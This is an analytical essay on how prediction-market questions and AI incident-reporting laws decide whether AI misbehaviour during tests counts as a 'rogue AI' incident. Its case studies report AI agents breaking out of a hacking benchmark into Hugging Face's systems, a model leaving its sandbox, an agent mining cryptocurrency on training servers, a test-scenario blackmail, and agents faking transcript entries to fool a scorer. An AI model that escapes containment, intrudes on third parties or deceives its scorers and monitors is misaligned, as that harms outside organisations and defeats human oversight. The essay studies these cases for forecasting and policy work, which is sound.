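Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* also considers why the model was trained. In its example, a graduate student trains an AI to break out of toy sandboxes, and the AI then breaks out of a real one at a cloud provider. This wouldn't count, because the creator says the market is about AI systems spontaneously developing harmful goals, not about their being more capable than intended. That distinction is coherent, but it would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because someone would have to decide how closely OpenAI's models, which were running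 a hacking benchmark, resembled the student's.

### By effect

An exclusion can also rely directly on who owned the affected systems:

> An event is excluded as a test only if every affected system was simulated or supplied for the test.

This wording excludes the blackmail scenario and any exercise in which a model breaks out onto a tester's second machine. It does not exclude the Hugging Face break-in, the Irregular cases or AISI's tests, although AISI's tests may still not meet the definition of the event if failed attempts don't count.

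Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* uses much the same idea. The "user" in the title is the user of the hardware that receives the copy, rather than the person who was running the AI. The question therefore excludes a controlled demonstration of a deliberately designed AI virus without having to define a test, because nothing in the demonstration happens against that user's intent.

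The word "every" matters because a test can involve both simulated and real systems, as AISI's did. Without it, a trader could argue that the exclusion covers a test run mostly on simulated networks.

The word "affected" is too loose. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's agents created nearly one million shortened links for the attack on Hugging Face and tried to read the company's private Slack messages, though some of the attempted actions were not confirmed to have succeeded. The link-shortening service was real and had nothing to do with the test, but it is unclear whether the agents "affected" it or just used it heavily. A drafter who cares about break-ins should write "gained access without permission" instead.

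"Supplied for the test" can cover too much. OpenAI owned the package server and the research infrastructure that its agents exploited. In a sense it had supplied both, but it had not offered either as a target. A tighter version deals with all of this:

> An event does not count if every system that the AI entered was simulated, or its owner had offered it as a target.

This exclusion is slower to apply than an exclusion by setting, because finding out who owned a system takes longer than finding out that a test was under way. The information may also be missing, and the exclusion as written does not specify what to assume in that case. A default is worth adding: "If the evidence does not establish that a system was real, treat it as simulated."

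### When the question is about escape

An exclusion by effect lets in every test that touched real outsiders, however the model reached them. In the Irregular cases the models did not have to defeat anything to get online. If the question is about harm to third parties, these cases belong in it. If it is about escape, it needs a further condition:

> The AI system must also have circumvented a technical control that its developer or tester had set up to confine it.

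The condition needs its last few words because almost every break-in circumvents some control, even if it is only the victim's login page. A condition that mentioned only "a security control" would include all the Irregular cases again. The condition also needs the word "technical", because AISI's prompt listed systems that were off limits, and a trader could otherwise call that list a control.

A condition that the AI system circumvented a control is harder to apply to groups of agents. If one agent finds a flaw in the sandbox and hundreds of others go through it, most of them did not circumvent the control themselves. The criteria should therefore treat the condition as met if any AI system involved in the event circumvented the control.

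Fortune (2026) reported that the unreleased OpenAI model had left its sandboxes during other tests without hacking into any other company's systems. Those exits would count if the question asks only about containment, but not if it requires access to a third party's computers. Question writers have to settle this in the definition of the event, because excluding tests doesn't resolve it.

The table shows what each exclusion does to the seven episodes. "In" means only that the exclusion does not remove the episode.

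| Episode | Setting | Deployment | Instruction | Effect | Effect plus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail | Out | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Claude Mythos Preview, sandbox exit | Out | Out | Exit out, public posts in | In | In |
| ROME, cryptocurrency mining | In | Out | In | In | In |
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | Out | Unclear | Unclear | In | In |
| Claude models, Irregular | Out | Unclear | Unclear | In | Out |
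| AISI's cyber tests | Out | Unclear | Unclear | In | Out |
| OpenAI models, Irregular | Out | Unclear | Unclear | In | Out |

Neither version of the effect exclusion rules out the Mythos Preview case, because the model reached the real internet. The clause about what a person meant to happen excludes the exit, and the public posts don't meet the definition of the event, since posting on a website is not a break-in. So a question about escape probably needs the effect exclusion, the control condition and the clause on human intent together.

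### An exception for official findings

The Manifold market built on the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a project that catalogues risks from AI, excludes some tests and then readmits a few of them. It runs to the end of 2045, and traders had it at 60% in early 2026. Apart from a rule on who must document the incident, Manifold's criteria contain the following conditions:

- The system must be "deployed", which the text explains as "used in the real world, not just a lab demo". This is a deployment condition with a gloss, and the gloss doesn't settle much. GPT-5.6 Sol was in use in the real world as a product, but the copies that attacked Hugging Face were not.
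- The system must act "on its own initiative". It must either gain access to a restricted system or give somebody else new access that its operators did not intend.
- The restriction must exist because misuse could cause serious harm. The examples are control systems for critical infrastructure, private stores of severe cyber exploits, and files for designing dangerous biological, chemical or nuclear materials. Hugging Face's credentials and private code don't obviously belong on this list.
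- Nobody may have explicitly told the AI to break into "those systems". The word "those" is helpful here, because it ties the instruction to the systems that the AI actually entered. An order to attack a benchmark target is not an order to attack Hugging Face.
- A government body or international organisation, or news coverage citing one, must describe the event as a serious breach or use equivalent language.
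- Successful use of the access as a weapon is unnecessary. In borderline cases the creator or moderators weigh the evidence and tend not to count ambiguous or thinly documented incidents.

The criteria then exclude "pure red-team tests on fake or fully simulated systems", unless an official body later regards them as "a genuine breach of real restrictions".

The exclusion is narrower than it first looks. It doesn't apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because the company's systems were neither fake nor simulated, so the exception isn't needed. The market would still probably resolve NO on that event alone, because of the deployment condition and the list of high-risk systems. Reading only the line about red-team tests would therefore give the wrong impression.

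The exception seems to do little good. If officials find that a supposedly simulated system was real, the exclusion never applied, so the resolver could have reached YES without the exception. If the system was simulated, the exception can let an official's careless description turn a harmless test into a YES.

It could also give the wrong result when a source only looks official. *OECD's OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classes the break-in as an incident and as disruption of critical infrastructure. The entry marks its summary as AI-generated, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report the information as the OECD's official view. This entry concerns a real event, but a hurried resolver could rely on a similar entry about a simulated one.

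An exception is more useful when the exclusion in front of it is broad:

> Events during an evaluation do not count, unless the developer, the affected organisation or an official investigator reports that the AI system entered a system whose owner had not agreed to the test.

This wording counts the Hugging Face break-in and the Irregular cases. It usually gives the same answers as an exclusion by effect, but it assumes that a test affected nothing outside the test unless somebody reports otherwise. That assumption protects against misread transcripts, but it makes a false NO more likely when the victim has noticed nothing and the developer keeps quiet.

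The condition should require a report of facts, not a particular description. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against making a resolution depend on somebody saying particular words, because people under pressure choose vague or softened ones. The MIT-based market has this problem because it requires officials to call the event "serious" or "major".

### Markets that look at what was damaged

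Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* handles tests differently for physical and digital incidents. A "serious incident" requires death, serious injury or more than $100,000 in damage, not counting damage to testing equipment. The creator's examples of such equipment are a broken robot arm and a car that crashes in a testing environment. The exclusion covers only the equipment, so a bystander killed by the car during a test would presumably still count.

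A "cybersecurity incident" means revealing sensitive data, giving access to protected systems or deleting important data "in production environment". It's unclear whether those last words apply to all three or only to deletion, and whose production environment counts. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify on any sensible reading if it had happened in 2025.

The same market also has a stricter option, for cybersecurity incidents directly attributable to misaligned agent behaviour. It requires unambiguous evidence that the AI acted "maliciously and intentionally" in pursuit of goals beyond those its user or developers intended. One commenter objected that nothing would ever satisfy this and that the result would reflect the resolver more than the question. The creator replied that the option was deliberately strict, to avoid resolving on speculation or rumours. Traders at one point gave it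 a 46% chance, which suggests that some expected a more generous reading.

The commenter had a point, since OpenAI's agents were looking for clues about an automated scorer, and it's debatable whether that is malice. A drafter who adds a motive requirement to keep out laboratory results may also exclude the Hugging Face break-in, for a reason unrelated to testing.

### Thresholds that exclude tests without mentioning them

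Another market in Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* series copies a Metaculus question on whether an AI system will replicate itself like a computer virus before 2030. The fine print doesn't mention evaluations. It requires copies on at least 50 devices, of which at least 10 must have a different owner from the rest. If one company owns 41 of 50 infected devices, the event doesn't count, but it would if one more device outside the company were infected.

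A laboratory can therefore run replication experiments on thousands of its own machines without affecting the answer. If an experiment escapes and spreads to other people's computers, it counts, even though it began as a test. Both cases can be resolved without deciding what a test is.

Other conditions in the fine print exclude demonstrations too. At least one copy must be running and have replicated itself in turn, so 50 dormant copies of a model's weights would not be enough. The replication must continue without human control, although a deliberate release can count.

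The fine print requires different owners but allows them to be willing participants, so an experiment on machines lent by ten universities would satisfy it. Adding "who had not agreed to take part" would exclude such experiments.

Thresholds can also exclude real events. An AI that spread to nine strangers' computers would be alarming, but a question that required ten outside devices would still resolve NO. Ten is not an absurdly high bar, though. The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, although it was not a copy of the model.

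A money threshold is a much blunter way to exclude tests. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires more than $100 million in damage during 2026. No ordinary red-team exercise will reach that threshold, but nothing publicly known about the Hugging Face break-in suggests that it would either. The market also excludes harm from a system "operating as designed", which could lead to the same argument about instructions.

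### Two Metaculus questions on unauthorised access

Two older Metaculus questions show how much the wording can matter. Question 16014 asks whether an AI system will "be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access to another computer system" before 2033. Metaculus wrote the question's background section before any of the seven episodes. There it explains "independently" as without human guidance, and contrasts this with a 2018 attack on the company TaskRabbit, in which a hacker used an AI-controlled network of hijacked computers.

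By November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face break-in, forecasters had this question at 95%, according to the related forecasts listed on Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023).

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's note on liability under the main US anti-hacking statute, describes OpenAI's models as breaching Hugging Face "with no direct human instruction". It also describes Anthropic's models as gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems. These 2026 events closely fit the question's title, so on an ordinary reading the question resolves YES unless the criteria exclude tests.

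The strongest case for NO rests on the phrase "without human guidance". People had started all of these agents and told them to hack something, so if any instruction to hack counts as guidance, none of the break-ins was independent. But under that reading, an attack on anyone wouldn't count if the agent had been given a general instruction to practise hacking, which the author can hardly have intended.

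Metaculus question 34397 is about when an AI will gain unauthorised access to systems outside its "designated environment". In July 2025 the median forecast was July 2028, and the middle half of the distribution ran from January 2027 to May 2030. By November 2025 the median had moved later, to June 2029. If the Hugging Face break-in counts, the event happened earlier than three quarters of the July 2025 distribution.

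Because this question asks for a date, an exclusion can change the answer even when it doesn't prevent a YES:

- If tests count, the answer is January 2026 at the latest, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems.
- If the criteria exclude evaluations but not training, the answer could be May 2026, when OpenAI's agents used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face during training runs.
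- If the criteria exclude both, none of these events counts and the question stays open.

"Designated environment" works well for the Hugging Face case but is awkward for AISI's tests, where the testers had left internet access on. A model may be allowed to use the internet but not to log in to a particular site. "Authorised boundary" would cover both situations.

Newer questions can avoid the problem of whether a test counts by naming a specific incident. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"* asks whether the agents in the July 2026 incident took any OpenAI model weights. This approach only works for incidents that have already happened.

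### Matching the title to the criteria

Many people will see a question's title and probability but never its exclusions. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* lists more than a hundred forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, each cut to a single line. The self-replication question appears there as "AI system self-replicates on the internet like a virus", at 82%. A reader who pictures an AI escaping by itself can't tell from this line that a criminal deliberately releasing one would also count.

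The same timeline gives "Rogue AI emerges before 2031" a 21% chance, whereas Manifold's market on a public "rogue AI" incident by 2029 has stood at 89%, despite its earlier deadline. "Rogue" probably means something much milder in the Manifold market, which counts attempts and interprets them liberally, although forecasters may instead disagree about the risk.

Metaculus's checklist includes checking whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the resolution criteria. For an escape question, a mismatch can mislead in either direction. Suppose the title is "Will an AI escape its developer's control before 2028?" If the criteria exclude all evaluations, the public will take a NO after the Hugging Face break-in to mean that no AI escaped. If the criteria count any unauthorised access, people may take a YES to mean that an AI escaped when a contractor had left a connection open.

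Excluding events by setting can also hurt traders. Anyone who foresaw a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and bet on a question whose title seemed to cover it, could lose because of the exclusion. Astral Codex Ten records the slang term "rulescuck" for someone who makes an otherwise prescient bet and loses on a technicality in the criteria.

The question's title should claim no more than the criteria can support, whichever way the question resolves. If the criteria exclude tests by setting, the title should include "outside testing". If they require the AI to be deployed, the title should specify "a publicly released AI", if that is what the drafter means. If they exclude tests by effect, a suitable title is "Will an AI system break into another organisation's computers without anyone intending it?" The title should use the word "escape" only if the criteria require the AI to have got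 past a control meant to confine it.

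## How laws on AI incident reporting word the same exclusion

Laws that make developers report serious AI incidents also have to specify whether misbehaviour during a test counts, so question writers can borrow their wording or learn from its faults. California excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", while a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's wording probably excludes the Hugging Face break-in, and California's probably doesn't.

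### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in 2026. It requires developers of the largest AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone or something gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
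- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines such risks by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the incident must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

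Only the fourth kind excludes tests, so if a model under evaluation got out of control and injured someone, the developer would still have to report it.

The exclusion is also narrow, because "this behavior" refers to the deception. It covers a red-team exercise that pushes a model to disable its own monitoring, but not a model that does so during a mathematics test.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the definition to the Hugging Face break-in soon after OpenAI disclosed it. Nobody had been hurt, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. They thought the evaluation exclusion arguably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skill on set tasks, not an attack on a real company. They found the other conditions harder to settle. It was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply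 used every available means to finish the task. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, because the break-in was far less harmful than mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. They concluded that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to report the break-in.

METR later found that agents had faked entries in their transcripts, which strengthens the case that the agents used deception. But the fakes METR saw were meant to fool an automated scorer, which may not be part of the developer's "controls or monitoring", and they are weak evidence of a catastrophic risk.

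An official from the state's Office of Emergency Services had already testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The quote doesn't show which condition the hack failed to meet, so it settles little about the exclusion.

Mission Local's article also shows how a summary can distort this kind of clause. It describes SB 53 as covering a limited set of incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation", including injury and death. That wording excludes incidents by setting, which the law doesn't do. A resolver who relied on the article would rule the incident out on learning that ExploitGym was an evaluation.

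### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026 (Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The published text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) is a draft dated July 13. It would require developers to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

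The bill has four kinds of covered incident too: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Each must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The definition of a loss-of-control scenario repeats the exclusion.

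The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in "a controlled environment", simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to look for flaws. The exclusion also covers "other structured testing", so it would apply to the Hugging Face evaluation even if the evaluation was not red-teaming because OpenAI had plainly lost control of the environment. The bill doesn't define structured testing, but ExploitGym's set tasks and automated scorer make it structured testing in any ordinary sense, whether or not the sandbox held.

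A better argument for covering the break-in depends on the words "outside of". If they refer to a place, the attack on Hugging Face's servers happened outside the test, although it began inside. If they refer to an occasion, the exclusion applies because the attack was part of an evaluation run. The second reading seems more natural. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* also notes that the bill may not cover the event that helped prompt it. The draft dates from three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so it presumably wasn't worded with this case in mind.

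The exclusion applies no matter how much damage the AI does. If a model broke out of a structured test and caused $100 million in losses, the developer would have no covered incident to report. The Department also could not use the bill's emergency power to order a shutdown, because it must first determine that a covered incident occurred. SB 53 avoids this result because its harm-based categories have no exclusion for tests.

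Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation since July 23, the day it was introduced. A question can borrow the bill's wording, but it cannot resolve on reports filed under the bill unless Congress passes it.

### Purpose and occasion

California's exclusion depends on the purpose of a test, while the bill's depends on whether a test was under way. The table shows how each exclusion applies to a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

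| When the deception happens | "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | "structured testing" |
|---|---|---|
| In a test of whether the model will deceive its monitors | Excluded | Excluded |
| In a mathematics benchmark | Not excluded | Excluded |
| In a hacking benchmark, on the way to a real company's servers | Not excluded | Excluded |
| In training | Not excluded | Probably not excluded |
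| In ordinary work inside the developer's company | Not excluded | Not excluded |

The middle rows matter most for an escape question, since evaluations produced most of the real break-ins known so far.

California's phrase is the better model, but it is risky to copy it unchanged. In SB 53, "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. In a question about unauthorised access, it would mean unauthorised access, and a hacking benchmark is designed to elicit something very close to that. A trader who wanted a NO could argue that the exclusion covers the Hugging Face break-in after all. To prevent this, the drafter can specify the target:

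> An event does not count if it happened in an evaluation designed to make the AI system enter the computer system it entered.

This leads to much the same answers as a clause about what a person meant to happen, and it relies on evidence that is usually written down, such as a benchmark's documentation or a tester's plan.

Legislators may still have good reasons to prefer the broader phrase, since a duty to report every alarming test result could overwhelm an agency. Arnold and Llerena also warn that a badly designed duty can encourage companies to skip risk assessments or do them less rigorously. A forecasting question doesn't require anyone to file reports, so its drafter has much less need for a broad exclusion.

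### New York, a second federal bill and the EU

New York's RAISE Act has the same exclusion as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text published by the New York State Senate lists the same four kinds of incident, and only the one about deception mentions evaluations. Arnold and Llerena write that Illinois's SB 315 uses an identical definition. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore raise the same doubts under New York's law as under California's, but New York's law was not yet in force.

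The two states differ on when a developer has to report. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that New York would give companies 72 hours instead of 15 days, and would also require a report if they reasonably believed an incident had occurred. This is sensible for an emergency office, which wants early warnings even if some prove mistaken. But a question that resolved YES on the filing alone could resolve incorrectly, because the developer might later find it had been wrong.

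The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a draft dated July 22, copies California's four categories but removes the injury requirement from two of them. One of the two is "loss of control" of a model, a term the draft doesn't define. The Hugging Face break-in would have a much better chance of qualifying under this draft than under California's law.

But the injury requirement had also kept harmless tests out of that category. Without it, the definition doesn't exclude a sandbox exit that the tester requested, if somebody calls it a loss of control. Drafters who loosen one condition should check what else it was excluding.

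The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and has no separate exclusion for tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI bases its reporting commitments on that definition and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. If the Hugging Face break-in qualified, it would most likely be as a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether it qualified would depend on how serious the breach was, and it would not matter that it began in an evaluation.

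### Resolving a question on a legal category

A drafter could also use the law's entire definition and ask, for example, "Will a developer report a critical safety incident under SB 53 before 2028?"

This has advantages. The definition already exists, and lawyers and officials have tried it on an actual case. Developers are legally required to report and face civil penalties if they break the law, so the evidence doesn't depend entirely on their goodwill. California's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. New York's must include the same four things, according to IRMI, which publishes information on insurance and risk. A resolver with such a report could probably settle the question in a few minutes.

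The resolver is unlikely to see an incident report. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. Officials can share them with the governor and the legislature, but even those copies may be redacted to protect trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The AI Kill Switch Act would similarly exempt non-public information from federal, state and local disclosure laws. New York may be somewhat more open. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes the state's law as expanding access to incident reports, but wider access for officials would not help a forecasting platform.

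From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. A question could use that report, but its contents will be anonymised and aggregated, so a resolver might learn that there were three incidents but not which models were involved or whether any of them had broken into anything.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page that links to the reporting portal, also invites members of the public to submit incidents. A question that requires only that "a report was filed" could therefore resolve YES because someone submitted a form about a news story. The criteria should at least require that the developer filed the report.

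A lack of reports also isn't reliable evidence that nothing happened. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Harm thresholds

Legal categories also tend to require more harm than an escape question should. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This leaves out the near misses that many forecasters care about most, though it may be a reasonable way to limit paperwork. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the similar cases that Anthropic and Meta disclosed triggered the law.

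SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it would not require a developer to report a smaller model's escape, whatever the damage.

These conditions can make a forecast hard to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance of another break-in like the one at Hugging Face before the deadline. If one in four such break-ins would meet the legal definition, and the public would learn of half of those in time, the best forecast is 5%. A reader who took that as the chance of a break-in would underestimate it by a factor of eight.

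*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, refers to "dozens of recent incidents where AI models escaped testing environments". A question that required an official statement that an AI had escaped could resolve YES on that sentence, while one that required a critical safety incident under state law could still be open, because California's emergency office found that the most famous of these incidents did not qualify.

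A legal category is therefore safer as one way to reach YES than as the only way. If a government body publicly finds that an incident met the statutory definition, the resolver can use the facts in that finding. Without such a finding, the resolver should still apply the question's own definition.

### Definitions that change while a question is open

Legislatures can amend a law after people have started forecasting on it, and California seems likely to. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18, calls for recommendations on updating the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them those that large developers had recently reported. The recommendations published in November propose expanding incident reporting. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations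 Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January.

Suppose a question opens in December 2026 and refers simply to "a critical safety incident under SB 53". If the legislature broadens the definition in the spring, a break-in that would have resolved the question NO in January could resolve it YES by summer, even though AI systems were no more dangerous. People who forecast early would then have been predicting, without realising it, whether California would change the definition.

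The drafter can fix the definition in place:

> "Critical safety incident" has the meaning that SB 53 gave it on the date this question opened. Later amendments do not change the meaning.

Fixing the legal definition as of one date keeps the question stable but weakens its link to official reports. Once the law changes, developers will file under the new definition, and a resolver will have to work out whether each incident would have met the old one. Following the law as amended keeps the reports usable, but the question's meaning can change. For a question lasting several years, it's usually better to copy the useful words into the criteria without citing the statute, so nobody has to track amendments.

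Where developers file reports could also change. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal reporting law or standard as equivalent to the state's, and developers can then comply by following the federal rules. Those rules don't have to require a report to California. A question that counts only reports to the state could therefore resolve NO even if developers were reporting escapes to the federal government.

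## Ranking the sources that can decide the question

A clause about who owned a system, or what a tester intended, is useful only if the resolver can find out. The evidence is in documents, and a famous incident produces dozens of them, most of them secondhand. A source hierarchy specifies which documents can decide the answer.

### Three jobs for a source

A source can alert the resolver to an event, establish the facts, or settle a dispute about them. If the criteria require only "credible reports", the resolver uses the same sources for all three. In the invented example of the AI that copied itself to an "outside server", the resolver decided the question from a headline when they should have gone on to read the tester's report.

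Alerting needs no standards at all. An anonymous post will do, because the resolver then goes and looks for something better.

ROME, the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency, became widely known through a post of this kind. The researchers described the mining in *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical paper whose abstract covers training software and benchmark scores. The passage starts around page 15, in a section headed "Safety-Aligned Data Composition". Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* dates the paper's upload to December 31, 2025. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) appeared 66 days later, on March 7, and still called the paper new. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the finding gained broad attention that week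 after Alexander Long, who runs the AI company Pluralis, pointed out the passage on X. A resolver who searched only the news in February could easily have missed an event that the agent's developer had already described publicly.

The resolver should use the paper's date, not the date of the news. The Block reports that the team revised the paper in January, so if the exact date matters, someone should check that the December version already contained the passage. Neither date shows when the mining took place, and the researchers wrote only that the alerts brought them together "early one morning".

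The news stories were useful for drawing attention to the event but much less reliable for establishing facts. Live Science reported that the agent had left its "testing environment" and that the behaviour "wasn't seen in the training stage". But according to the paper, the alerts involved training servers. The researchers wrote that their first signal came from security monitoring and not from training curves, which describes only how they noticed the behaviour. If a question covers the developer's own machines and excludes tests but not training, a resolver relying on Live Science could answer NO where the paper supports a YES.

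The stories also differ on motive. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided more computing power and money would help with its tasks. Live Science said the agent had made no conscious decision to mine. Both were interpreting the paper's phrase "instrumental side effects".

All three outlets say ROME was responsible, but the passage in the paper refers only to "the agent". The passage comes from a section about assembling training data, some of which the team produced with other models, including Claude. The researchers' references to reinforcement learning suggest that the agent was their own model, but a question that depends on whose model it was would need more evidence than this.

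### A ranking

The following text keeps alerting separate from establishing facts:

> Any source may alert the resolver to an event, but the resolver must establish each fact about it from the highest-ranked source that covers that fact. The sources rank in this order: (1) a technical incident report or system card by the developer, the affected organisation or whoever ran the test; (2) a statement by the affected organisation, or by the developer about its own models; (3) a report by an outside tester, a government institute or an official investigator; (4) a news report that names and links to one of these documents; and (5) other news reports. Social media posts do not establish facts, but a post by one of the parties counts as that party's statement. A party's guess about something it could not observe does not count.

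Technical reports come first because they contain details that others can check, such as times, system names and counts, though they vary a good deal. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI's 37-page report is almost all text, while Hugging Face's slightly shorter post-mortem includes lines of code and evidence from the company's systems.

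A technical report can also omit information the criteria need. Forlini found that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Companies can use ExploitGym's standard templates unchanged or customise them, so the benchmark's documentation doesn't show what these agents were told. Anyone applying a clause about human intent therefore has to rely on OpenAI's statement that the agents' actions were unintended. That is probably good enough here, since nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted to hack Hugging Face, but it might not be where a company's intent is less clear.

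The affected organisation belongs near the top because it may be the first to know, and for a while the only one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on July 16, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Hugging Face already knew that someone had broken into its production infrastructure and taken credentials. It had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried it out from start to finish, and reported it to law enforcement. These are most of the facts required to apply an exclusion by effect. If only the developer's documents had counted, there would have been no source to resolve the question from during those five days, and perhaps none at all if OpenAI had never made the connection.

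Hugging Face was much less able to identify the attacker. It said it did not know which model was involved, and suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Both guesses were wrong, which is why the sample text excludes guesses. A resolver on July 16 could have established the break-in but not an escape, because a criminal might have been running the agents.

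Outside testers and government institutes come third because they usually work from someone else's records. METR, for example, depended on transcripts that OpenAI selected. OpenAI supplied a broader set after METR noted gaps in its second draft. METR's private report included over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish thirty of them. If an institute ran the test itself, as AISI did, its incident report belongs at the top.

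A news report that links to a primary source is useful mainly for leading the resolver to that source. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributes its facts to Hugging Face, so a resolver knows to look there. The headline of Axios' article the next day, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), is slightly wrong, but a resolver who reads the article will see that OpenAI had blamed a combination of models.

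### Matching the source to the fact

No single ranking of sources suits every fact equally well. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recommends separating three claims: what the models did, what the system around them permitted, and what Hugging Face confirmed. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, took a similar approach the day after OpenAI's announcement, setting out in order the three documents then available. The ExploitGym paper from May described the benchmark and its limits on outside connections, Hugging Face's disclosure described the intrusion, and OpenAI's statement identified the models.

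A drafter can do the same for each condition in the criteria:

| Fact that the criteria need | Who can observe it | Source in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody entered a real system without permission | The system's owner | Hugging Face, July 16 |
| An AI system did it | The developer, and often the owner | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 |
| Which model did it | The developer | OpenAI, July 21, with more detail on July 28 |
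| No person meant it to happen | The developer or tester | OpenAI, July 21; prompt unpublished |
| The AI got past a control | Whoever set up the control | OpenAI, July 21 |

If a row has no plausible source, its condition probably shouldn't be in the question. Motive is a common example, since even the people who hold the transcripts may disagree about it.

### When sources disagree

A ranking settles some conflicts, but not those between two documents of the same rank, or between a high-ranked document that mentions a fact in passing and a lower one that investigates it. The conflict rule has to cover these:

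> If sources disagree about a fact, the one that presents more direct evidence for it prevails, regardless of its rank, date or how widely it was reported. If an author has corrected a document, the corrected version counts. A denial without evidence does not count as a disagreement. If the conflict remains, the fact is treated as not established.

A source's access to the relevant records matters more than its publication date. Later authors have had more time, and preferring the latest document often gives the right answer. But OpenAI's statement on July 21 was better than Hugging Face's on July 16 about which models were involved because OpenAI had the models' records. If the two companies had disagreed about which of Hugging Face's servers the agents had entered, Hugging Face should have prevailed, even though it published first.

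The hardest conflict so far is between two primary sources published on the same day. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, and includes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal them. METR concluded that the agents could already produce the flags and mainly wanted clues about the scorer. OpenAI had access to far more data, but METR addressed this point at length, with extracts from the agents' reasoning, while OpenAI dealt with it in a few general sentences. The words "sets out" in the sample rule therefore favour METR. A rule that preferred the source with access to more evidence would have favoured OpenAI, and would let developers win almost every dispute about their own models.

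Smaller conflicts between sources are usually easier to resolve. Willison dates Hugging Face's detailed post-mortem to July 27, while Forlini dates it to July 29. An OpenAI update dated July 28 links to the post-mortem, so July 29 is probably wrong. A resolver who needed the date could check Hugging Face's page.

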